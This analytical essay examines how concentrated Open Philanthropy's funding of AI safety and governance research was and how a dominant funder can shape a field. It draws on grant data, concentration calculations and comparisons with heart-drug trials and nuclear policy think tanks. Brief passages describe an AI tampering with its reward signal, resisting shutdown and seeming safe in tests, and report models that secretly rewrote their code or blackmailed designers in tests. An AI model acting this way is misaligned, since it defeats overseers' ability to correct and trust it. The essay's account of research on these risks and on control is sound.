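Dafoe's own research agenda is weaker evidence that the ideas came first. Dafoe (2018) dates the first draft of *AI Governance* to July 2017, the same year Open Philanthropy made a grant to Yale for his work. The agenda was fairly broad. Its abstract lists job losses, inequality and markets dominated by a few firms alongside totalitarianism and an AI race, and it has headings on surveillance, redistribution and public opinion. But domestic politics takes up about five pages, compared with about seven for international security and nine for AI safety. No heading mentions discrimination, policing or medical decisions.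 Surveillance comes under forms of government, which suggests Dafoe treated it mainly as a threat to democracy.

Dafoe explained in the preface that he concentrated on extreme risks because he was writing for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who prioritized them, not necessarily because they were the most important risks. He especially thanked Karnofsky and Muehlhauser, among others. This is unusually direct evidence that a researcher had funders' priorities in mind, though philanthropists were only part of his audience and he may well have shared their view. Open Philanthropy also wasn't his only backer. He also thanked the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute for funding in *GovAI Annual Report 2018*.

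Critics can accept that the ideas predated the funding and still argue that funding determined which ones grew. Open Philanthropy partly agrees in its guide to its methods, saying it found that its interest in a cause, including its willingness to pay, was "a major driver" of the giving opportunities it came across.

Work on other subjects continued in Oxford with other funding. In a programme that began in 2011, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne developed the method behind the famous claim that 47% of jobs may be at risk from automation. Sandberg recounts that this research later moved to separate Oxford programmes on employment and the future of work. It continued after catastrophic risk attracted a rich donor, though the two subjects ended up in different institutions.

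### Did the funder see the danger early?

In 2016 Karnofsky described how a program that learns by earning rewards might go wrong. A game-playing program tries to raise its score. A much more capable system could instead tamper with the signal that reports its score and resist being shut down, and it might seem safe in tests until it could do so. He acknowledged that work on this problem might be futile, since the technology could be more than a century away.

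By 2025 the concern was much less speculative. Some models had secretly rewritten their own code or tried to blackmail their designers in artificial tests, according to Open Philanthropy, and GPT-5 had reached OpenAI's threshold for high risk of biological and chemical misuse. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award for work on the methods behind modern AI, had signed the 2023 warning about extinction. Neither owed his scientific reputation to Open Philanthropy, and Hinton signed shortly after leaving Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers. The British government had also set up an institute to test advanced models.

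The governments' interest is weaker confirmation than Hinton's, because experts with Open Philanthropy funding helped create it. Open Philanthropy counts among its successes a cybersecurity test and a biology test that evaluators use on new models before release. It also funded Redwood's research on keeping control of models that try to defeat their safeguards, and the British institute now does this kind of research too. That institute has also hired people who took courses the funder paid for. A government that relies on these tests and staff hasn't reached its view independently, although it could have rejected the advice. Even the warning that Hinton and Bengio signed came from a grantee, the Center for AI Safety.

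Foresight about one danger is also weak evidence that the whole agenda was balanced. A funder could be right about dangerous models and still have given too little attention to job losses or police surveillance. Even within its chosen subject, Open Philanthropy admitted that it had been slow to act on its view that more capable AI made technical safety research more valuable, and in 2025 it was trying to catch up. It was glad that a smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had been making its own grants in the meantime. This is a good reason to want several funders, even if the largest has an impressive record.

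### Disagreement within the portfolio

Open Philanthropy has a formal argument for "worldview diversification", Karnofsky's term for putting substantial money behind each plausible worldview. He used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour one kind of giving, such as helping poor people now, protecting future generations or improving the lives of chickens.

He imagined a funder choosing between ten worldviews, one of which looks five times as good as each of the others, and assumed that spending ten times as much on a worldview would do only twice as much good. If a fixed sum does 1 unit of good when spent on any of the other nine, a funder with ten such sums does 5 + 9 = 14 units by spending one on each worldview, but only 5 × 2 = 10 by spending all ten on the favourite.

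Karnofsky also made an ethical argument. If people with different values negotiated before they knew which of them would be rich, they would probably agree that anyone who ended up with far more money than the rest should spend some of it on the others' causes.

Open Philanthropy spread its money widely. In 2019 its largest area was still global health and development, at more than $327 million, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected*. When Karnofsky left in 2024, Open Philanthropy said that worldview diversification and hits-based giving remained central to how it chose causes and grants.

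But Karnofsky's examples are choices between causes, and a grant to help chickens doesn't help a researcher who studies biased software. His negotiation argument seems to apply to her too, since she and the funder disagree about which harms matter most. He could answer that diversification makes sense only between worldviews of roughly similar expected value. He thought most of AI's importance came from the possibility of transformative AI, so work on present harms may not have met that condition in his view. If so, the argument doesn't protect her, because the funder decides which worldviews are close enough in value to fund.

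The AI governance grants are better evidence of pluralism. In 2016 Open Philanthropy funded Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had argued for years against Yudkowsky's fear that a single AI system might rapidly outgrow everything else. That year it also funded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the digital-rights group.

Hanson was hardly an outsider, though. He was a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute and took over a blog that began as the institute's group project. He disagreed about how AI would develop but shared the funder's interest in the distant future. Open Philanthropy lists 37 grants up to 2020, and 14 of them went to four groups with a similar outlook (the Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute, 80,000 Hours and the forecasting group AI Impacts). AI Now and Data & Society, whose leaders wanted more attention to present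 harms, received none. The list doesn't show whether either applied or would have accepted the money.

In a later call for proposals on AI governance, Open Philanthropy invited work in six areas: technical governance, policy development, the policies of leading AI companies, international governance, law, and analysis of strategy and threats. Researchers could disagree about much within those areas. Someone who wanted to study wages or benefit claims would have had to present the project as law or policy development and hope the staff agreed.

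### Who else could have paid

AI companies had plenty of money and the best access to the technology, but they had little reason to pay for unwelcome findings. They also had no need for some useful research. Open Philanthropy says there is often little commercial incentive for work like that of its grantee Epoch AI, which publishes data on models and computing power.

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 practitioners for *Signals in the Noise*, a paper on how outsiders might detect AI systems operating beyond human control. They concluded that steady funding from outside the industry would be the most valuable structural change, and that philanthropists could pay for such monitoring now. Good Ventures is only partly outside the industry, because its founders have a stake in Anthropic.

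Government grants and university posts usually involve review by several people, which limits the power of any one patron. But that review can also make it hard for a new institute to raise money and hire, as it did for the Future of Humanity Institute in its early years. Academic funders prefer research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a place in one discipline, and Sandberg says the institute began with none of these. It had only three salaried researchers besides its director, and it sometimes took on less relevant projects to pay the bills. Outside academics on appointment panels also restricted whom it could hire.

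It still produced 40 journal papers in less than two years. People who shared its priorities saw these demands as a distraction, but those who thought its outlook too narrow might have welcomed them, because its members had to write for scholars who didn't already agree with them.

With many small donors, no single person could have ended a project. But few small donors have time to study an obscure proposal, so they tend to favour causes that are easy to explain. Groups that rely on donations can also depend heavily on one person. According to Open Philanthropy's 2015 survey, one unusually large gift provided about $525,000 of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's funding in 2013, roughly two-fifths of what it raised that year. The Center for AI Policy had several private donors and still shut down.

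Researchers can also combine these sources. According to Open Philanthropy, many of its main grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single funder. If a group accepts no more than about half its budget from Good Ventures, each extra dollar from another donor lets it accept about one more from Good Ventures. A $250,000 donation could therefore add $500,000 to the group's budget, provided Good Ventures also wants to support the group.

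## How concentrated the funding was before 2023

A research group can only balance its donors if it has several to choose from. When Open Philanthropy began funding work on AI, hardly anyone was giving money for AI safety. Farquhar (2017), in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, estimated worldwide funding in 2016 at about $6.6 million, with the largest part going to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His figure for 2017, about $9 million, must have been a forecast, since he published it in February. It went out of date in March, when Open Philanthropy recommended its grant of $10 million a year to OpenAI, more than Farquhar's total for the whole field.

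Whether AI safety funding really doubled that spring depends on how much of OpenAI's work counts as safety research. Later estimates have similar problems.

### The record year by year

Stephen McAleese collected several estimates of AI safety funding in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* (2023) and made his own from funders' grant databases. 80,000 Hours estimated that effective altruists spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. Toby Ord estimated that spending on AI risk in 2020 was between $10 million and $50 million. McAleese counted $73 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and about $307 million from its founding to mid-2023. Cremer and Kemp, in *Democratising Risk*, and Campos and Schiff also give running totals.

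| Estimate | Period | Amount | Type | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar | 2016 | $6.6 million | Annual | All sources |
| Farquhar | 2017 | $9 million | Annual, forecast | All sources |
| 80,000 Hours | 2019 | $40 million | Annual | Effective altruists |
| Ord | 2020 | $10–50 million | Annual | All sources |
| Cremer and Kemp | To December 2021 | $196 million | Cumulative | Open Philanthropy |
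| McAleese | 2022 | $73 million | Annual | Open Philanthropy |
| McAleese | To mid-2023 | $307 million | Cumulative | Open Philanthropy |
| Campos and Schiff | To 2023 | $330 million | Cumulative | Open Philanthropy |

In the table, the $40 million for 2019 is one year's spending, while the $196 million for 2021 is the sum of about six years' grants. The fivefold difference between them therefore doesn't measure growth in funding.

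The running totals agree fairly well. The $196 million plus the $73 million for 2022 makes $269 million, so McAleese's total implies another $38 million in the first half of 2023. Campos and Schiff's higher figure may include grants from later that year.

Annual figures are less reliable, because Open Philanthropy often made grants that lasted several years. In 2021, it gave $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley. Counting the whole grant in 2021 adds $11 million to that year and nothing to the next four, while spreading it out adds $2.2 million to each year. The $55 million grant to Georgetown's centre in 2019 was larger than 80,000 Hours's estimate for all of effective altruism that year, so 80,000 Hours must have spread the grant over its five years or left out at least part of it.

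Every figure in the table covers AI safety as a whole, including technical research. McAleese also excluded work on jobs, fairness, privacy and disinformation, which he thought were less neglected. His totals can show what share of the money for research on catastrophic risk came from Open Philanthropy, but not what share of the money for AI governance did. Muehlhauser listed governance grants but didn't add up the sums, so his list doesn't give that share either.

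### The other funders

Musk's $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute in 2015 was larger than everything Farquhar counted for 2016, presumably because the recipients spent it over several years. Musk gave far more to OpenAI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) puts donations to OpenAI in its first four years at about $137 million. Roughly a third of that, around $46 million, came from Musk, compared with $30 million from Open Philanthropy.

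The Future of Life Institute later became a large funder itself. It launched a $25 million programme on AI safety with support from the cryptocurrency billionaire Vitalik Buterin, and in 2021 it received a cryptocurrency donation worth about $665 million. McAleese didn't include the institute among his major funds. If it had spent a tenth of that donation in 2022, it would have nearly matched Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants for the year. How concentrated the funding appears therefore also depends on whether one counts the money donors have or the money they give out.

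Jaan Tallinn, who made his fortune in technology, supported the field through several organisations. He co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and funded the grants programme of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which the *Timeline of AI safety* dates to 2017. From 2019 he was the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the second-largest regular funder of AI safety, after Open Philanthropy. He was also the main donor to the first round of Lightspeed Grants, a programme that helped to start the Center for AI Policy. Much of the money from these grantmakers was Tallinn's, though a researcher who saw them listed separately might take them for independent sources.

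The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given about $30 million to AI safety by mid-2023, less than a tenth of Open Philanthropy's total. In 2022 its grants included $2.2 million to the Alignment Research Center and $1.3 million to Redwood Research, both of which do technical work. In early 2023 it also supported the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

The Long-Term Future Fund served a different group of people from Open Philanthropy, often paying individuals to learn new skills, change careers or do independent research. Its median grant was $23,000, compared with $265,000 for Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants. About $5 million of the $10 million it gave in 2022 went to AI safety. But Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of its money that year, so independent researchers the fund supported still depended partly on Open Philanthropy, although different people judged their applications.

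The cryptocurrency exchange FTX opened its Future Fund in February 2022, and for a few months the fund was a serious rival to Open Philanthropy. McAleese estimates that it had given about $32 million to AI safety by August. Its grants included $5 million to Ought, a nonprofit building an AI research assistant, $1.5 million to Lionel Levine at Cornell for alignment theory, and $250,000 for a survey about when AI would exceed human performance. The fund seems to have accepted only about 4% of applications, so most applicants would still have needed money from elsewhere.

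FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the Future Fund closed. Many recipients of donations made after 11 August had to return them. McAleese therefore left out donations made after 1 August, and he warns that the $32 million figure could still be too high if the fund never paid some of its earlier grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund would have needed more than four years at its 2022 rate to give away $32 million.

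### One year counted two ways

McAleese's figures make it possible to calculate how concentrated the funding was in 2022. The usual index is the sum of the squares of the funders' shares. It is 1 if one funder supplies everything, and 4 × 0.25<sup>2</sup> = 0.25 if four funders give equal amounts. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal funders that would produce the same index, which is easier to picture.

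The narrow version of the field contains the four main grantmakers. The wide version adds safety research that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture paid for. It also adds about $1 million each from universities, individual donors and members of Giving What We Can, who pledge to give away at least a tenth of their income.

| Source, 2022 | Amount | Share of narrow field | Share of wide field |
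|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $73 million | 62.4% | 48.0% |
| FTX Future Fund | $32 million | 27.4% | 21.1% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $7 million | 6.0% | 4.6% |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $5 million | 4.3% | 3.3% |
| Four companies | $32 million | – | 21.1% |
| Universities, individuals and pledgers | $3 million | – | 2.0% |
| Total | | $117 million | $152 million |

For the narrow field, the index is 0.624<sup>2</sup> + 0.274<sup>2</sup> + 0.060<sup>2</sup> + 0.043<sup>2</sup>, or about 0.47. That is as concentrated as a field with about 2.1 funders of equal size.

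The wide calculation requires an assumption about how the companies divided their $32 million. If each of the four spent $8 million, or 5.3% of the total, the index is 0.480<sup>2</sup> + 0.211<sup>2</sup> + 0.046<sup>2</sup> + 0.033<sup>2</sup> + 4 × 0.053<sup>2</sup>, plus a negligible amount for the three smallest sources. This comes to about 0.29, equivalent to 3.5 equal funders. Counting the companies as one source raises it to 0.32.

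Widening the field lowers Open Philanthropy's share considerably, but it still gave more than twice as much as any other single source. The result also depends on McAleese's guesses. He estimated the companies' spending at $19 million to $54 million by multiplying the size of each safety team by a typical salary, then doubling that to cover other costs. His range for universities was far wider, from $220,000 to $64 million, depending on how much loosely related research he counted. With the top figure for universities, Open Philanthropy's share falls to 34%.

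McAleese chose a low figure for universities partly because he believed effective altruist funders were already paying for most of the academic safety groups he knew. A professor's university affiliation is therefore weak evidence of who funds the research.

The year 2022 was also unusual because the FTX Future Fund was making grants. Without them, funding for the narrow field falls to $85 million, while Open Philanthropy's share rises to 86% and the index to 0.75, the equivalent of 1.3 equal funders. These figures probably better describe what researchers faced that December, after the FTX money had gone.

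The index measures only how the money was divided among the four grantmakers. McAleese treats all four as part of effective altruism, so a more even split might not have helped a researcher who rejected the movement's priorities.

### From AI safety to AI governance

Open Philanthropy provided at least roughly 60% of the governance funding from these four grantmakers. By mid-2023 the other three, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future Fund, had together given about $70 million for AI safety of all kinds. Even if all of that had gone to governance, Open Philanthropy's $105 million for the Georgetown centre would have been 60% of the combined total, before counting its other governance grants. Its true share was probably much higher, since the other three gave a lot of their money to technical research.

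This calculation counts the Georgetown centre as part of the field, which is debatable given its focus on national security. Even excluding the Georgetown grants, Open Philanthropy probably dominated funding for research on governing transformative AI, but these totals aren't enough to calculate its exact share.

Researchers who studied present harms had other funders. The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, had raised $26 million by 2017, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy. The donors were the Omidyar Network, the Knight Foundation, the Hewlett Foundation and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. The initiative raised the money to spend over time. Spread over four years, it would be $6.5 million a year, somewhat less than the $9 million Farquhar forecast for all AI safety spending in 2017 but still a comparable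 sum.

Several foundations were already paying for research on AI's effects on society, which weakens the claim that Open Philanthropy built a field nobody else would pay for. The claim is reasonable for research on catastrophic risk. The critics' claim that one funder dominated also has to be limited to research on advanced AI, at least for those early years.

Some private gifts for AI were much larger. In 2018 Stephen Schwarzman, head of the investment firm Blackstone, gave MIT $350 million to set up a college of computing, slightly more than Campos and Schiff's total for all of Open Philanthropy's AI grants by 2023. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, gave $125 million to the AI research institute named after him. These gifts paid mostly for building AI and teaching computer science, so including them would misleadingly make Open Philanthropy look like a minor donor to research on how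 to govern AI.

Government money is harder to classify. In 2022 Britain's main research funder announced £117 million (about $150 million) for doctoral training in AI, enough for at least 500 students. "Responsible and trustworthy AI" was one of several priorities, which also included health, agriculture and defence. Some of those students may have studied governance, but the announcement doesn't give a separate sum for it. In the United States, the National Science Foundation planned to spend $20 million on AI safety research over two years, but $5 million of that came from Open Philanthropy, so counting the full amount as government money would overstate the government's share.

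### How much each institute depended on the funder

A field's average can hide large differences between institutes. If one institute gets 90% of its money from Open Philanthropy and another with the same budget gets none, the average is 45%, far from either one's actual share. The three institutes in Oxford and Cambridge that did much of the early academic work on existential risk and AI governance differed in roughly this way.

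Open Philanthropy had given the Future of Humanity Institute more than $14 million by December 2021. Its list of governance funding shows five grants to the institute, the first in 2017, so the average was about $2.8 million a year. The institute's total budget in 2013 was about $1 million. If its income from other sources had stayed at that level, Open Philanthropy would have provided nearly three-quarters of its money. This estimate is rough, because the institute had other donors, including Musk, and some of the $14 million may have been for use in later years.

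GovAI was probably more exposed. It began inside the Future of Humanity Institute, so cuts to the institute could have hurt it even if its own grants continued. Open Philanthropy funded Dafoe at Yale in 2017 and at Oxford in 2018, then funded GovAI by name in 2020. GovAI also had other donors, such as the Leverhulme Trust and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but it isn't clear whether any could have replaced Open Philanthropy.

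By contrast, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had no grants in Open Philanthropy's database when Gertler looked. Its researchers may still have had reason to care about the opinions of Tallinn, its co-founder, or Musk, who sat on its advisory board.

Gifts from other donors could also make a group less dependent on Open Philanthropy, but no one could plan for them. In 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute received $15.6 million from an anonymous cryptocurrency donor and $4 million from Buterin. The anonymous gift was about as much as the Future of Humanity Institute had received from Open Philanthropy over five years.

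Most institutes couldn't count on such a gift. Suppose a group with a $3 million budget loses $2.4 million a year from Open Philanthropy. Replacing that money would take 11 grants of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's median size ($216,000), or 104 of the Long-Term Future Fund's. It would also take a fifth of the two funds' combined giving to AI safety in 2022. The group might instead win one unusually large grant, but it would be competing with every other institute in the same position.

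Such a break would have affected Open Philanthropy far less. Its AI safety grants made up only about 12% of what it had given away by mid-2023, and it could have moved $2.4 million to another institute without much effect on its plans.

The purpose of a grant matters as well as its size. Longterm Wiki's *General Support of Centre for the Governance of AI* records $51,000 for a GovAI workshop on computing strategy in September 2022. GovAI might have cancelled the workshop without that money, but it might have had to lay off researchers if it had lost a grant for general support.

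## How a funder can shape research without giving instructions

A funder that provides most of an institute's money can influence what the institute and the wider field study without ever giving an order. It can do this through decisions that each look ordinary, such as whom to support and which students to train. Researchers and other donors make some of these decisions themselves, based on what they think the funder wants.

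The table lists six ways this can happen. They leave different traces, so evidence for one may have no bearing on another.

| Mechanism | Who decides | Trace it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of grantees | The funder's staff and donors | Differences between successful and failed applications |
| Fitting proposals to known priorities | Researchers | Changes in one person's topics after a call or a grant |
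| Fellowships | Programme staff, and people deciding whether to apply | Later careers of fellows and of applicants who narrowly missed |
| Self-censorship | Researchers, sometimes on a colleague's advice | Abandoned drafts and confidential testimony |
| Staff moving between funder and grantees | Employers and the people they hire | Job histories, and grants to former colleagues |
| Other donors following the leader | Other donors | The order and timing of grants, and internal notes giving reasons |

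### Choosing whom to fund

In a hypothetical field of 100 researchers, 50 study catastrophic risk and 50 study present harms such as biased hiring software. A funder supports 30 people in the first group and 10 in the second. If everyone without a grant leaves, the share of researchers studying catastrophic risk rises from 50% to 75%, even though nobody changed their mind.

Suppose 100 newcomers then arrive in the same proportion, 75 studying catastrophic risk and 25 studying other topics, perhaps because they trained with the people who stayed. If 60% of the first group and 20% of the second again receive grants, that funds 45 and 5 people, so 90% of the newcomers with grants study catastrophic risk. Including the original 40 grant recipients, the share is 75 out of 90, or 83%. Each round of selection triples the ratio between the two groups, from 1:1 to 3:1 to 9:1.

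A much milder preference has the same effect more slowly. If the funder supports 50% of one group and 40% of the other, the ratio between them grows by a factor of 1.25 each round. After ten rounds it is 1.25<sup>10</sup>, or about 9.3 to 1, so the first group again makes up roughly 90% of the total. A grantmaker looking at a single round might reasonably think the difference is too small to matter.

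This result depends on rejected researchers leaving the field. If other donors fund half of those rejected in each group in the first round, they add 10 researchers who study catastrophic risk and 20 who study present harms. The totals become 40 and 30, and the share studying catastrophic risk falls from 75% to 57%. Several foundations did fund research on present harms, so the version of the example without other donors would exaggerate the effect on AI policy research as a whole.

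Karnofsky's and Muehlhauser's explanations of which work they wanted to fund are direct evidence that Open Philanthropy selected by subject. It is harder to tell how much this changed the mix of researchers. The 60% and 20% success rates are invented, and calculating the real ones would require data on failed applications, which the public database left out. Even with those rates, an outsider would need to know whether the applications on present harms were weaker or merely less interesting to the funder.

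### Honest scientists and a biased field

Selection can also change what a field believes. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, use the example of a group of heart drugs to argue that a company can lead a scientific community to a false conclusion without corrupting anyone in it.

In the late 1970s, cardiologists disagreed about drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown of Harvard had proposed that suppressing irregular heartbeats might prevent heart attacks, but warned that the drugs could be dangerous. His group judged a drug by whether patients died, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured irregular heartbeats instead, which took days or weeks. Drug companies chose to work with researchers like Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies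 cancelled his contracts.

Morganroth held the same views before and after he worked with the companies. But their money let him publish a lot, and prolific researchers like him wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels. Eventually even researchers without company funding adopted his way of measuring success. In 1989 a large trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

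The money could have swayed these researchers without their noticing, so Holman and Bruner built a computer simulation in which that can't happen. In it, 20 scientists compare giving a drug with giving none. They don't know that giving the drug succeeds 45% of the time and giving none succeeds 50% of the time.

In each round, every scientist runs trials of whichever option they currently think is better. They share the results with the colleagues they are connected to and revise their beliefs using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for taking new evidence into account. Each scientist can initially run between 50 and 100 trials per round. They use different methods, so one scientist's trials may make the drug look better than it is. Now and then a scientist leaves, and a newcomer adopts the method of someone already in the field. A scientist's chance of being copied is proportional to the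 number of trials they run.

The company pays for extra trials by any scientist whose method overstates the drug's benefits by more than a set margin. It asks for nothing in return, and the scientists don't consider who paid.

If all 20 scientists run 75 trials each, any four of them have a combined 20% chance of passing on their method to the next newcomer. If the company gives each of those four 100 extra trials, they run 700 of the field's 1,900 trials instead of 300 of 1,500, and their chance rises to about 37%. Their results also make up more of the evidence that their colleagues see.

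In the simulations, even modest funding made the community significantly less likely to settle on the better option, and more funding reduced the likelihood further. Communities with very different methods often failed to settle on the better option even without a company, so the funding made an existing weakness worse. If all the scientists used the same method, the company had no effect because it could not favor one method over another.

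Holman and Bruner then added a public agency that supported any scientist who ran more than 75 trials per round. A scientist who would run only 60 trials alone could qualify with 20 more funded by the company, while a colleague who ran 70 without help could not. The agency therefore tended to support scientists the company already funded, and the community did worse than it had without the agency. It did much better when the agency ignored trials that the company had paid for.

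The company in this model knows every scientist's bias in advance, which no real funder could. In later simulations, the company had to learn from experience which scientists produced the results it wanted. It could still lead the community to a false conclusion, most easily when the scientists' methods varied widely.

### From answers to questions

Open Philanthropy's critics mostly worry about which questions researchers ask, whereas Holman and Bruner's model is about the answers researchers reach. Holman and Bruner can say that the community in their model went wrong because they themselves decided beforehand which option was better. There is no comparable fact about how many people should study extinction and how many should study police surveillance.

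One part of the model also works differently when funding affects which questions researchers study rather than which answers they reach. Funded trials of a heart drug can persuade other cardiologists that the drug is safe, but a funded paper on engineered viruses doesn't suggest that biased hiring software is harmless. People who study the software can continue their work if someone pays them.

The part about newcomers applies better to AI governance. Students can pick up a supervisor's questions as easily as a supervisor's methods, and a supervisor with more money can take more students. A university could also repeat the public agency's mistake. If it hires people for their publications, it may favour those whose publications Open Philanthropy funded, without knowing or caring what Open Philanthropy thinks.

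The model fits AI governance most closely where researchers are trying to answer the same question, such as when transformative AI will arrive. Their methods differ, and some tend to give earlier dates. A funder that mostly supported those methods could shift the apparent consensus even if every forecaster was honest. Unlike a drug company, which profits from a wrong answer, a foundation that wants to prevent a catastrophe has good reason to want the right date. But it may judge a method sound because the results agree with what it already thinks.

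### Fitting a proposal to the funder

Researchers can also change what they propose without being asked, because they can read a funder's published priorities. Sometimes only the wording changes, as when a legal scholar adds a paragraph about transformative AI to a plan for research on liability. The application alone could therefore mislead, and one would have to compare the papers the same person wrote before and after the grant to find a real change of direction.

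*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) gives a good estimate of how hard it is to get medical researchers to change direction. The US National Institutes of Health sometimes invites applications on a particular disease, population or method. Myers compared the subjects of 453 of these calls, from 2006 to 2009, with the past work of scientists who might have applied.

*Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) found that the scientists mostly applied to calls close to their earlier research. More money attracted more applications, but closeness mattered far more. Being in the closest 1% had an effect roughly 100 times as large as being at the 80th percentile.

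In the abstract of an early draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers estimated that moving a scientist by one standard deviation took a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. He described this as a qualitatively small change of direction. In the abstract he published in 2020, he omits the figure but still calls the costs of switching large.

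It is unclear what this implies for AI governance. Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant was $265,000, far less than $1 million, which suggests that its grants could seldom have led an established researcher to change direction. But a fourfold increase adds $1 million only for someone who starts with about $330,000 a year, and people who write about policy don't have to run a laboratory. If the ratio matters more than the amount, someone with $65,000 a year would need $260,000, which is close to the median grant. Even this comparison is rough, because many of the grants went to organisations.

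The best direct evidence from AI governance itself is the preface to Dafoe's research agenda. It shows that he adjusted the emphasis of one document to suit its readers, but not that he gave up a subject he would otherwise have studied.

Steering does not necessarily lower the quality of research, either. Myers found that targeted calls for proposals attracted more productive scientists, which might more than offset the calls' extra cost.

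### Entering the field and moving within it

If changing an established researcher's subject is expensive, reaching people who haven't chosen one may be much cheaper. A fellowship can pay for someone's first year in a field, introduce them to colleagues and give them a reason to turn down another job. The programme's staff choose fellows from people already interested in the subject.

AI governance provides direct evidence of this mechanism, at least in how people enter the field. Open Philanthropy's 2022 grant for the Horizon fellowships put ten people in think tanks and nonprofits, though the list of placements can't show what they would have done without the money.

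Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would help show how much a fellowship changes what people work on. If 70% of the fellows and 60% of those applicants worked on catastrophic risk five years later, the fellowship would seem to have changed the path of about one fellow in ten. The 70% figure alone would be accurate but would make the effect look much larger.

People also move between the funder and the organisations it supports. A grantmaker who used to work at an institute knows its staff and tends to understand their ideas quickly. Someone at the institute who hopes to become a grantmaker has a reason to learn which ideas the funder takes seriously. These effects can occur without favouritism, and hiring from the field has benefits, since a funder with no experience of it would choose grants badly.

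Several such moves are on record. For example, Gertler moved to Open Philanthropy, and Horizon's founders had been Open Philanthropy consultants. These moves are direct evidence of close relationships, but showing an effect on research would require further evidence, such as grantmakers approving proposals from their former employers more often than colleagues without such ties approved similar work.

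### Self-censorship in nuclear policy research

On self-censorship, nuclear weapons policy research is a closer comparison to AI governance research than medicine is. In both fields, much of the research takes place in think tanks, and researchers advise governments on dangerous technology. In *No such thing as a free donation?*, Egeland and Pelopidas asked whether donors with an interest in keeping nuclear weapons influence what nuclear policy think tanks produce.

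One survey examined the published donor lists of 45 of the world's leading foreign policy and defence think tanks. It counted donors that were either companies that help to make or maintain nuclear weapons or governments that rely on nuclear deterrence, including those that depend on an ally's weapons. Effectively all the think tanks had accepted money from at least one such donor, with 58% listing a company and 91% listing a government. Many didn't publish exact sums, so the survey shows that the practice was nearly universal but not how much each think tank depended on the money.

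In 2020 and 2021, Egeland and Pelopidas also interviewed nine current or former think tank analysts and four grant managers. Two of the managers had worked for governments, one for a weapons company and one for a foundation. The researchers chose some interviewees at random and others deliberately, and asked people to suggest more. They wanted to find out how donors exert influence, and didn't claim that the 13 people represented the whole profession.

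Direct censorship was fairly rare, but it did happen. One analyst said a director had cancelled an entire project because of pressure from its main funder. Another described a think tank that closed after a government suddenly withdrew its grants, for what the analyst believed were political reasons.

Self-censorship was much more common, and all but one or two of the analysts admitted to it. When asked whether they had ever avoided a topic because donors or managers would dislike it, one analyst replied "all the time". Two of the grant managers had relied on this. The one at the weapons company hoped that recipients would hesitate before contradicting its interests. A former grant manager at a foreign ministry said that the ministry's main deterrent was the power to refuse future funding.

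Even so, Egeland and Pelopidas thought that donors had most influence when they decided which people and questions to support. They call this "perspective filtering", and it closely resembles Holman and Bruner's selection. Such filtering doesn't require a single dominant funder. Nuclear policy research has many donors, but one analyst said that the donors interested in the analyst's own topic all had broadly the same view. Another found that having several donors increased intellectual freedom, while a third said that trying to satisfy them all reduced an argument to a banal consensus.

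The interviews are good evidence that these things happen, but weak evidence of how often. People who had left a think tank over a lack of freedom may have been especially willing to talk. Egeland and Pelopidas also had a stake in the question, because their programme at Sciences Po in Paris refuses money from donors with an interest in nuclear weapons.

The donors' motives differ as well. A company that makes nuclear weapons could lose business if its grantees argued successfully for disarmament. Good Ventures would lose nothing comparable if a grantee argued that unemployment matters more than extinction. Research on Anthropic is a closer comparison, because Moskovitz and Tuna have a stake in the company.

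AI governance also has direct testimony, chiefly Cremer and Kemp's reports that colleagues feared for their grants. It comes from fewer people than the nuclear interviews, and mostly from one side. The nuclear grant managers privately confirmed that they used the prospect of future money to discourage criticism, whereas Open Philanthropy publicly disowned the warnings Cremer and Kemp had received.

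### When other donors follow

Small donors may treat a large funder's decision as useful information. A grant from Open Philanthropy suggests that experienced staff have examined a group and approved of it, and a refusal may suggest that they disapproved. Copying the decision can be sensible for a foundation with no AI specialists.

When donors copy each other's decisions, several donors behave like one. If five donors each have an independent 50% chance of rejecting a proposal, the chance that all five reject it is 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 3%. If four of them copy the first, that chance rises to 50%.

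Donors can make similar decisions without copying each other. According to the Wilson Center, the W. Alton Jones and Ford foundations had withdrawn money from nuclear security by the 1990s because they saw few chances to change policy. The Hewlett and MacArthur foundations later left the field for much the same reason. They may have learned from the earlier foundations, or all four may have drawn the same conclusion from the same disappointing results.

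In AI governance, it is easier to show that donors were connected than that they imitated each other. Open Philanthropy helped fund the Long-Term Future Fund and advised other philanthropists, but those philanthropists turned down most of its recommendations, which counts against the idea that they simply followed its lead. Even if the funders that rejected the Center for AI Policy had all listened to the same third parties, that would not necessarily mean they were deferring to Open Philanthropy.

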